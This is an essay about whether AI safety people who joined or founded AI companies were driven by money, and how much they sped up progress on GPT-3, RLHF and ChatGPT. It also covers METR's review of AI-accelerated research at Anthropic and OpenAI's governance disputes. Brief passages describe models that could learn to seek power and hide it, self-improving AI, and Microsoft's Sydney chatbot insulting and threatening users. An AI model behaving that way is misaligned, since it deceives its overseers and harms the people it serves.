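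### Mechanize and the shortage of clear cases

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and received much of its funding from AI safety donors, to found Mechanize in 2025. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems can practise office and programming tasks. In its launch announcement, the company noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. People who had valued Epoch AI as a neutral source of evidence thought the three researchers were clearly motivated by money.

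Barnett says he held his views before he planned to start an AI company, and he recalls no such plan until shortly before he founded one. He says he had been arguing against the case for AI catastrophe, and against proposals to pause AI, in hundreds of comments and posts since at least 2023. He thinks speeding up AI is good for the world, and says he is one of very few people who have studied the arguments about AI's dangers closely and still work openly to accelerate it. He also says that if he had only wanted money, he could have kept quiet or founded a company that did the same work under a safety label.

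A reader answered that this ruled out lying but not self-deception, since people will give up a lot to keep thinking well of themselves. The objection is sound but limited. Unlike most people accused of rationalising, Barnett can produce dated evidence of what he thought before he had a stake. He didn't yet have one in 2023, so it could hardly have shaped his opinions then, unless he already expected to profit from AI some day.

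In a discussion of *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (abrahamrowe, 2026), an essay about the pull of Anthropic's money, Laing wrote that effective altruists always seem surprised when people move from AI safety to making AI more powerful. Ben West, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied in May 2026 that he knew of few real examples. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI co-founder, seemed to him to have wanted a profit from the start. West described Mechanize's founders as effective altruists whose unusual moral and factual beliefs led them to the opposite conclusion from most of their peers, and he asked for better examples of the shift Laing had described.

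A commenter called calebp thought West was asking for evidence that would rarely exist. If money corrupted clever people from this movement, they would appear as "thoughtful people with reasons that are hard to dismiss quickly", much like the people in question. West didn't disagree, but said this felt like "privileging the hypothesis", or giving an explanation special attention merely because someone has suggested it.

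West's point that the founders argue well and calebp's point that a corrupted person would argue just as well can both be right. Neither shows whether the founders are corrupted. Records like Barnett's could show this, as could a written promise to leave if some particular thing happened.

Marcus Abramovitch pointed to another group, the Anthropic employees who work on pretraining after going through AI safety programmes such as MATS, which trains new researchers. West knew only a handful of them, but thought they had always been comfortable with that kind of work. One person had told him that the main thing he learned on a safety fellowship was that he didn't fit in, because he wasn't worried about human extinction in the way the others were. On this account, the programmes took in people who were already comfortable with the work, rather than people who were later corrupted. That reflects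 better on the individuals, but it is hardly better for the programmes' donors, who may be paying to train AI company staff who never shared their fears.

West said that people who regretted working on more powerful AI most often told him they had known they disagreed with their leaders but had thought leaving would be even worse. He would therefore put more effort into giving such people somewhere to go than into detecting corrupt colleagues, which is practical advice whichever side is right. But a person who wanted to keep a well-paid job might also tell himself that leaving would be worse, so these accounts don't show that money played no part.

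In the essay, abrahamrowe suggested a test that people can at least try on themselves. He was about to start a small charity and had job offers that paid far more and promised vague influence over AI. When he imagined the same jobs at his existing pay, or without being close to power, he found that "they lose all appeal". Nobody else can run this test on him, and a person who badly wanted one of the jobs might not run it honestly. Still, it detects something that West's search for converts misses, because money can affect which jobs a person considers without changing their beliefs about AI.

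### The costs of staying out

Jan Kulveit argued in the comments on Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened?* that people who avoid AI companies on principle give up recognition as well as pay. His own research group had received little credit for its restraint, and he thought individuals fared no better. His example was Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo had praised for his integrity. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, resigned, and then warned the public about the company with the authority of a former employee. Kulveit argued that if Kokotajlo had been even more far-sighted, he would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him.

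Other readers offered a real example for the comparison, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI whom Ngo considers one of the best theorists in the field. One reader searched YouTube for both men and found many talks and interviews by Ngo, who has worked at two AI companies, but only a couple of presentations by Garrabrant. The organiser of some private retreats replied that in his circle having worked at an AI company counted against people, and that he would much rather invite Garrabrant. Someone else thought Garrabrant's work was too technical for podcasts. Another reader, who apparently had the same reputation for avoiding publicity, said he turned down most invitations because he disliked giving talks.

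People who stay out of frontier companies aren't always poor, either. According to ProPublica, MIRI paid Garrabrant $296,735 in 2024, not counting other benefits. He might earn more at a frontier company, but few people would call his MIRI pay a sacrifice. Kulveit says his own group found more money in 2026 and is now growing reasonably fast, though he thinks the basic problem remains.

People who have never worked for a frontier AI company can also get a hearing. Yudkowsky and Soares never did, and neither did Carl Shulman or the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who both have large followings among people interested in AI. A sceptical reader answered that most of these people were unknown outside the movement, and that the public does not treat Yudkowsky as an expert. Having worked at OpenAI probably does help in persuading ministers and newspaper readers. Ngo's examples of people who stood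 up to power include Kokotajlo and the directors who once dismissed Altman, but also Yudkowsky and the campaigners for a pause.

One problem with treating Kokotajlo as a reason to join an AI company is that he is famous because he was unusual. Suppose 50 worried researchers join an AI company, one leaves and warns the world, and the other 49 spend years improving its models. Outsiders will remember only the one who left, so they will overestimate how often joining works out. As one reader put it, people sometimes join the empire and leak its invasion plans, but far more often they end up helping with the invasion. Ngo thought that he and Kokotajlo had learned a lot at OpenAI about dealing with people who mislead them, but that neither had planned this and most of the safety researchers there had become worse at it.

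It is hard in practice to reward people for not doing something. Anyone can claim to have held back a brilliant idea, and an outsider usually can't tell a researcher who refused to join OpenAI from one who would never have got an offer. One reader proposed that people publish a digital fingerprint of a secret idea. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the text, but if the author later publishes the text, anyone can confirm that he had it earlier. Another reader considered this but gave up, because proving that he had a good version of an idea would take almost as much work as developing it. Job offers are easier to prove, since people can show them. Wei Dai got some of the credit that Kulveit thinks is missing when he disclosed that he had passed up Anthropic shares.

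Ngo accepted much of this, including that people listened to him in large part because of OpenAI. He thought he deserved more credit for his earlier departure from DeepMind in 2020, when he gave up money and prestige to do theoretical research at Cambridge. But he denied that the disadvantages of staying out of AI companies justified joining them. He thought a group that learned to honour people for turning down jobs would achieve more in the long run, even if it stayed small and lost those who could not bear the sacrifice. Several readers thought this too optimistic and wanted institutions that would help ordinary people afford to turn such jobs down.

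Kulveit's argument explains why decent people join AI companies and gives donors a good reason to support those who don't, but it doesn't show that joining makes AI safer. A doctor who refuses to prescribe a harmful drug may unfairly lose patients to one who will, but that doesn't make the drug any less harmful.

### Paul Christiano and the insider's case

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, OpenAI gave a board seat to Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI safety. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports, and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He had since founded a research nonprofit and become an adviser at the government centre that tests frontier models.

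Christiano joined OpenAI even though he thought that no company, OpenAI included, was on course to reduce the risk of permanently losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In a public statement he put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He feared that AI systems would soon take over AI research and improve themselves very fast, while companies were still training them in ways that could teach them to seek power and hide it. But he believed that "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". A frontier company could slow down when necessary, publish evidence about the dangers and help set common standards. He asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify, not by his presence. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had similar fears when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025.

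The post comes with some formal power. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and on its safety and security committee, but he can only observe meetings of the company's own board. The foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee, unlike any outside critic, stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds.

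Readers of his statement doubted how much this power would mean in practice. One pointed out that the worst dangers could come from training a model or using it inside the company, and a ban on release wouldn't prevent either. Another noted that nine people, including Altman, sit on both the foundation's board and the company's. Christiano and the committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, are the only members of the foundation's board who don't also have a vote on the company's, so the foundation's board is mostly made up of people it oversees.

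His finances are less of a worry. Christiano says he has no equity in OpenAI and had none when he joined the government. The foundation's announcement doesn't mention pay for the board seat. He is keeping his government post but will stay out of anything to do with OpenAI and out of all evaluations of AI models. This protects OpenAI's rivals from being evaluated by someone with ties to a competitor. But it takes one of the government's most experienced people off the work he knows best, which is a loss if the centre has nobody as good to replace him.

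Ngo wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to act with too little integrity, and that by joining the board Christiano was in effect agreeing not to speak plainly about AI companies. His objection had nothing to do with pay. Ngo gave up his membership of Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers where he thought Christiano had the most influence. Others were less concerned, and one argued that some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions and give up their public voice while others stayed independent and spoke freely. A reader replied that it was strange for everyone to accept that nobody could join such an institution and still speak freely.

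Ngo's fear is based partly on Christiano's earlier time at OpenAI. Ngo says that Christiano opposed the push to build much larger language models while he worked there, but that the company built them anyway. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from those years, and thinks outsiders took Christiano's presence as a sign that the company's plans were sound. If he is right, Christiano's time as an employee helped OpenAI's reputation a good deal but did little to change its course. However, a board member has more power than an employee, and Christiano has now said publicly that the company isn't on track.

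When he left in 2021, Christiano also signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes the clause that barred former staff from disparaging the company to anyone, and records that Kokotajlo was offered the agreement and did not sign. Christiano did not mention his own agreement publicly until readers asked him about it after his appointment. He then explained it in detail and disputed some of the critics' claims about its legal effect. The person who had pressed him found his explanation reasonable. OpenAI had said in 2024 that it would stop enforcing such clauses. Even so, his years of silence are a reason to doubt that he would tell outsiders quickly if the committee failed.

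Christiano warned readers that he was writing more softly because he was now a director. One reader mocked this, but another thought the statement was bleaker than most of what he had published before. Both reactions make sense, because he now saw more danger but was less free to describe it.

In his exchange with Ngo, Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that taking a job at an AI company to gain leverage over its leaders was a weak plan for people worried about AI. He said Anthropic's leaders had generally responded to good arguments without pressure from staff, though he acknowledged that they might have fooled him. He also expected employees to lose influence as AI took over more of their research. He thought it very unlikely that working to speed up a favourite company was anyone's best way to improve the world, and recommended working for independent evaluators, government institutes or company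 safety teams instead. His advice carries more weight than praise of Anthropic would, because it goes against the company's interest in recruiting idealists to its other teams.

Marks defended safety work inside companies because researchers there learn how developers really train their models and can put new safeguards into use quickly. He tested his own motives by asking whether he would be happy for every AI developer to have his results. If so, the work probably wasn't meant mainly to give his employer, Anthropic, an advantage. He admitted that he had been publishing less lately, which was "maybe a bad sign". Some of the unpublished work was too dull to write up, some would have revealed how Anthropic trains its models, and some made the models more valuable to customers, so he would have had to fight colleagues to publish it.

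## Did safety-minded founders speed AI up, or would it have happened anyway?

If AI would have advanced just as fast without them, the founders did little harm by building it, whatever their motives. People who worried about AI did much of the work that led to ChatGPT, and their names are on the papers, but it is much harder to establish whether somebody else would have done the same work soon afterwards. Estimates of how much they sped AI up range from about a week to several years, partly because people are estimating different effects.

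### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. OpenAI released its first, GPT-1, in 2018, and it attracted little notice. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work, which had no connection with safety research.

Dario Amodei, who oversaw safety work at OpenAI, wanted a larger model. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted one strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", so that people could correct it. His researchers joined Radford in building GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.

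GPT-2 also helped OpenAI raise money for its successor. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI, until a demonstration of an improved GPT-2 won him over in April 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied a computer with 10,000 advanced chips, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some of Amodei's colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but by Hao's account he insisted on using all 10,000 at once, arguing that OpenAI should build the largest model it could as fast as possible without releasing it immediately. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any similar model before it, and OpenAI began selling access to it in June 2020.

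Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic, was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the January 2020 paper on scaling laws. A well-funded rival could use that paper to estimate how much a model would improve with more data, computing power and parameters.

The evidence for what each person intended and argued for comes from interviews and memory, and the memories conflict. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby names Amodei, Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano as the safety researchers whose eagerness to scale up models started the race. Christiano told Richard Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo's account of these years in *What just happened?* is partly second-hand, because he had not yet joined OpenAI. He understands that Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China. One of his readers had heard from "a well-placed source" that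 Amodei opposed publishing the scaling laws.

Hao concludes that only OpenAI would have done this. Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT frightened them. Facebook's leaders turned down a similar request from their researchers. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have received $1 billion for such a vague goal. This is the best evidence that the founders made a difference, since Google and Facebook had the skill and the money, had seen GPT-3, and still held off for more than two years.

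Ngo thinks Hao goes too far, because computing power gets cheaper every year. Many companies, and later universities, could eventually have afforded a training run that needed a billionaire's backing in 2020. Google researchers had also invented the transformer, the design behind every GPT model, for reasons unrelated to safety. So somebody would probably have built large language models in the end. But safety-minded founders may still have made them arrive sooner, which matters a great deal to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time than it will get.

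### Human feedback and ChatGPT

GPT-3 wrote fluently but often didn't do what its users asked. Researchers fixed this mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and researchers then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano, Amodei, Brown and Jan Leike helped write an influential 2017 paper on the method. They used it to train systems to play Atari games and move simulated robots, with people judging less than 1% of what the systems did. Christiano and Leike saw the method as a first step towards supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

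OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-3 further and called the result InstructGPT. The people OpenAI paid to compare answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Human feedback therefore seemed to help users more than making the model a hundred times larger. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, pointed out that the small model had been trained on the preferences of the people judging it. Ngo at first thought this hardly mattered, then conceded that accounting for it could make the effect much smaller. Even a much smaller effect would have been valuable to a company selling a chatbot.

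Meanwhile John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had also worked on the 2016 paper about AI accidents, led a project called WebGPT, which taught a GPT model to search the web. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as safety work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers worried about AI joined him. Another OpenAI researcher recalls telling them at the time that this was a bad argument. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. A member of the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the human feedback but dropped the unreliable browsing. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

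### Geoffrey Irving at DeepMind

DeepMind's leaders were mostly scientists who instead expected powerful AI to come from agents learning by trial and error. One team was building a virtual world called Gaia in which agents would hunt and eat one another. Demis Hassabis, who ran the company, doubted that a system could learn much from text without experience of the world.

Irving moved from OpenAI's safety group to DeepMind in October 2019. He circulated a memo he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", in which he argued that text already contains what people have learned from experience. In 2020 he and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hassabis has said he expected Sparrow to fail, but it convinced him that "you needed RLHF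 to build a real chatbot."

Mallaby thinks Irving's arrival was the deciding factor at DeepMind. Hao gives more of the credit to GPT-3, which showed DeepMind what a large model could do. On either account, the influence on DeepMind came from OpenAI, and largely from its safety researchers.

Safety-minded founders may also have changed what kind of AI the industry built. Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route than agents trained by trial and error, so it was good to speed them up. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who replied to Ngo, still finds this convincing, partly because today's models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can read. Ngo doubts that this was the real motive. He says researchers who feared trial-and-error training should have hesitated to pioneer RLHF, which adds such training to a language model. Ngo may be right about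 their motives, but their work still did some good if Marks is right that language models are safer.

### Christiano's defence of human feedback

Two months after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that RLHF had so far mattered little to AI companies' profits, because a model trained simply to imitate good answers would do nearly as well. He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF if it did become important, and that safety researchers were too small a part of the field, and too little focused on speed, to account for much of the field's progress.

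Ngo complains that the original version never mentioned ChatGPT. Christiano discussed it at length in the comments under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, mainly with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared. Habryka thought human feedback was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot. He also thought the public had been underestimating language models and would have realized this by the time GPT-4 appeared.

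Habryka and Christiano then tried to estimate how much ChatGPT had sped AI up. Habryka guessed that it had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and he put total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. That is an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano thought might bring powerful AI forward by a week or two. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that ChatGPT's release had shortened the time until powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was more dangerous than most AI spending because more of it would go directly into building powerful systems, and that a race between Google and Microsoft might have much larger effects.

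Each man's figure depends on guesses that the other could have challenged. A third participant thought Habryka's totals were far too high. If they were, $10 billion was a larger share of the total, and Christiano's method would give a longer speed-up. No one in early 2023 could foresee how much money would follow. The two men were also estimating the effect of one product's release, whereas some critics count everything from GPT-2 onwards.

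In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that insulted and threatened some of its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney to imitate good conversations, without the kind of human feedback used for ChatGPT. If so, Sydney was a rough test of how much that feedback mattered. Habryka thought the result was unsellable, which would mean that Christiano had underrated his own invention. But Microsoft had also rushed the launch and connected the model to live search results, so the missing feedback may not have been the only cause of Sydney's behavior.

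Christiano conceded that the best argument for safety-minded people having done harm was about their part in training language models at all, and had little to do with human feedback. By his account, then, the more serious charge is against Amodei and the others who built GPT-3.

A reader of Christiano's retrospective argued that the work on human feedback either did no good, because others would have developed it anyway, or sped AI up, because they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently has real effects, and that one has to weigh the good ones against the bad. This is a fair answer if he discounts both in the same way for what would have happened anyway. One of Ngo's readers accused people in the field of "accounting fraud" for taking credit for the safety they added while treating the speed they added as inevitable.

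### What happened when people held back

Amodei says Anthropic held back the first Claude partly to avoid starting a race, but the race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. This suggests that one careful company can delay a race by only a few months, perhaps less. OpenAI's staff knew the people at Anthropic well, and if they suspected that a rival chatbot was coming, the unreleased Claude may have led them to launch sooner.

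The delay probably set Anthropic back a great deal. One of Ngo's readers called it one of the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety, since without it his grandmother might now be using Claude instead of ChatGPT. He also wished that someone with less at stake than Amodei would confirm the story. Ngo, who is hard on Anthropic elsewhere, gives the company credit for the delay. But the restraint didn't last long. By April 2023 Anthropic was telling investors it would spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best at the time, according to a pitch document obtained by the news site TechCrunch.

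The question is easier to test on a cheaper idea, letting language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Jan Kulveit's group kept quiet about it, as did Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who, Ngo says, knew of the trick more than a year before it became common. A researcher who later worked at OpenAI urged EleutherAI, a collective that builds freely available models, not to publicise it. The method spread anyway, and he now doubts that his caution made any difference. When several people find an idea independently and it costs almost nothing to try, "someone else will do it" is usually true. It is a much less convincing excuse for building GPT-3, which needed 10,000 chips and a company willing to bet them all on one model.

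Jaan Tallinn similarly argues that Anthropic could have raised its first money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He thinks the founders chose him and Dustin Moskovitz because they didn't want the profit motive to shape the company's early plans. The critic who challenged him came to accept that venture capitalists would probably have funded the company. Tallinn has a motive to believe this, since it clears him of having helped start another competitor, but investors' interest in former OpenAI researchers makes it plausible. If he is right, the sympathetic investors had much more effect on who owned Anthropic in its early years than on whether it existed.

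### AI that speeds up AI research

An early start matters more if AI systems help build their successors, because each gain then brings the next one sooner. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether this was happening at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

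Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and the figure fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to progress on messier work. But METR found nothing likely to stop the acceleration over the following year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation, AI that fully improves itself is less than a year away.

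These figures compare Anthropic with its own past. The dispute about its founders depends on how fast OpenAI or Google would be moving if Anthropic had never existed, which the figures can't show. The redactions are more useful here. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is true, Anthropic knows useful things that its rivals don't, so at least some of its progress would not be happening elsewhere at the same time. Keeping those things secret slows their spread, though any company would do the same with valuable trade secrets.

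Anthropic's statements became more alarming over the autumn. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called a factor above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, citing what it expected of future models more than what it had seen in current ones.

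This makes the early history more important, because if the people who scaled up GPT-3 brought it forward by two years, self-improving AI may also be arriving up to two years sooner, with that much less safety research behind it. Defenders of Anthropic can answer that an outside team could measure the acceleration only because a company willing to let it in was among the leaders.

### Three companies that each cite the others

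The founders' defence, that AI would have sped up anyway, works better for each company than for all of them together. As an invented example, suppose safety-minded people are essential to companies A, B and C, which would have a popular chatbot ready in November 2022, February 2023 and May 2023. Company D, which doesn't depend on such people, would have one ready in November 2025. Without A, the first popular chatbot would arrive three months later, but without A, B and C it would arrive three years later.

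| Who stays out | First popular chatbot | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | November 2022 | none |
| B alone, or C alone | November 2022 | none |
| A alone | February 2023 | 3 months |
| A and B | May 2023 | 6 months |
| A, B and C | November 2025 | 3 years |

The founders of B and C can truthfully say that their companies made no difference to when the chatbot arrived, and A's founders can say that theirs made only three months' difference. Yet together the three companies brought the chatbot forward by three years. The individual estimates are all correct, but in each one the founders took the existence of the other two companies as given.

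Ngo points out that people worried about AI were deeply involved in ChatGPT and the two chatbots that resembled it in 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude. So when someone at one of these companies said that somebody else would do it anyway, that other person was most likely a former colleague making the same excuse. The same problem came up between Christiano and Habryka when Christiano said he was confident that Schulman would have built something as good as ChatGPT without him. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stopped if Christiano had argued hard enough that the work was dangerous. He wanted an example of a team that Christiano's circle had not helped or influenced.

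For a founder deciding alone, the relevant rows are those where a single company stays out. Ngo thinks people should instead choose as if they were choosing for many others like them, because colleagues copy one another and tend to reason alike. On that view, the last row is the relevant one. But a founder who stays out can't make her rivals do the same, and if they ignore her example, she has given up her influence for a delay of three months.

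The date for company D matters most, and nobody knows it. Google showed a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it for general use. Character.AI, a start-up run by former Google researchers, opened its chatbots to the public two months before ChatGPT, and some early users were impressed. If either company would have had a hit by the end of 2023, the three-year delay in the table shrinks to about one year. But Google had the technology and declined to use it until competition pushed it to, and Character.AI might have found it harder to raise money if GPT-3 had not already excited investors. One of Ngo's readers, who doubts that the safety movement changed much, still puts its total effect at two to four years at most. A harsher critic of Anthropic's founders guesses that OpenAI's existence alone brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The two disagree about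 blame, but their estimates overlap, and both are far longer than the weeks Christiano and Habryka were arguing over.

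## What founders and companies did when safety and money conflicted

Nobody can know how the past decade would have gone without OpenAI or Anthropic, but there are good records of what their leaders did when caution meant losing money. These choices are the best available test of motive, provided that the person knew how much they would lose and did not expect to get it back. They are stronger evidence when the person did not think anyone was watching.

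### Greg Brockman's journal

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has kept a journal since 2010 to think through decisions. Elon Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of it for his lawsuit accusing Brockman and Sam Altman of turning a charity Musk had funded into a business. The journal's most quoted line is "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Courtroom reporters have dated the line to August 2017 and August 2018. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial (on FindLaw), dates it to September 2017. The 2018 date must be a mistake, since Brockman was weighing Musk's terms for running OpenAI, and Musk had left the board by August 2018.

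In the autumn of 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, but disagreed about who should control it. Local News Matters describes a proposal to give Musk just over half of a new company, and Brockman and Ilya Sutskever 11% each. That stake would have given Brockman his billion once the company was worth about $9 billion. He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics", so he was thinking about control as well as money.

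On 20 September Musk told the others that he would stop funding them until they committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about it, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI. On 6 November Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a business with a stated public purpose. He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted it three months later "then it was a lie". After a meeting with Musk, he wrote that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

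OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and argued that Musk had quoted selectively. Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, and by OpenAI's account he demanded most of the shares and said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI says Brockman's worry about lying concerned a particular offer, in which Musk wanted him and Sutskever to show their commitment by giving Musk two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff. They never accepted the offer, so in OpenAI's view they never lied.

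The longer extracts do help Brockman, because they show that he ranked a well-funded nonprofit second among his options, ahead of joining Musk's car company, Tesla. But he also expected Musk to say, "correctly", that "we weren't honest with him in the end". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) quotes the judge's view that a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intention to deceive, though more innocent readings were possible. When Altman described a new commercial venture to Microsoft in March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about it.

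OpenAI set up its for-profit arm a year later and moved nearly all its intellectual property and all its staff there. It told the public it had capped investors' returns, but the total cap was above $250 billion, according to the court's order, and only profits beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's 2023 investment came with a $60 billion cap that would grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in less than four years. A cap that high would limit investors' returns only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history.

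Brockman testified in May 2026 that his OpenAI stake was worth almost $30 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports. KTVU's *Live updates* puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion, which makes his stake about 3.5% of the total. He had invested none of his own money. In 2015 he told a prospective donor that he would give $100,000 himself. He never did, but he denied in court that this was a lie. Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given the nonprofit the $29 billion he held beyond his first billion. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026), he eventually answered that he had asked Altman how to donate and Altman had said he would get back to him.

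Brockman also owned stakes in Cerebras and CoreWeave, two companies that made deals with OpenAI, and he took part in discussions of those deals. He believed he had disclosed the stakes to Zilis, who joined OpenAI's board after Musk left. Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* (2026) that Brockman found it "very painful" to have his journal read out but said he wasn't ashamed of anything in it.

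The trial did not settle the question of motive. Musk dropped his fraud claims days before it began (AI Law Wiki, *Musk v Altman et al*), leaving claims that the founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal. Murray and Andhov (2026) point out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission or Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves.

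A ruling might not have settled what motivated the founders. Charities are allowed to own businesses, and in *Musk vs. Altman*, Roytburg (2026) reports that the nonprofit law professor Sam Brunson said Musk could hardly claim fraud unless the founders had explicitly promised never to create a for-profit subsidiary. A court could have found that they broke such a promise without deciding why, or that they never made one even if they were thinking mainly of money.

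The journal supports the charge of motivated reasoning more than the other two. Brockman wanted to be a billionaire, and he came to think the mission needed the structure that could make him one. He had a sound independent reason to think so, since Musk, who had no wish to enrich him, also believed the project needed billions. The need for billions also supports the structural charge, because a founder with no interest in personal wealth would have faced the same shortage. The journal is evidence that Brockman was insincere towards a donor, but it doesn't show that he disbelieved what OpenAI said about the dangers of AI, since people sometimes mislead a backer to help a cause they believe in.

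### Paying for silence

OpenAI later used its staff's equity to protect its reputation. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees who refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade any mention of its existence. Some people had only days to decide. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional opportunities to sell shares, so even those who kept theirs might be unable to turn them into cash.

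Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned that April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AI grew more powerful. He refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, which he said made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. This is a very clean test of motive, because he knew how much he stood to lose and had no reason to think that OpenAI would back down.

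OpenAI backed down within days of the report. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo therefore gave up much less than he had been prepared to. His refusal also made him famous, but he could hardly have counted on that when he left.

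The agreements are poor evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders believed in the dangers of AI, since people who sincerely think their company is saving the world may be even more anxious to stop criticism of it. They better support the structural charge, because a company about to raise money has a financial reason to keep its safety researchers quiet, and lawyers can add a clause for that purpose to a standard form without anyone senior thinking hard about it. Altman's signature makes his claim of ignorance harder to accept, though chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Dropping the clause did OpenAI little harm compared with the bad publicity of keeping it, so the reversal is weak evidence that its leaders had changed their minds.

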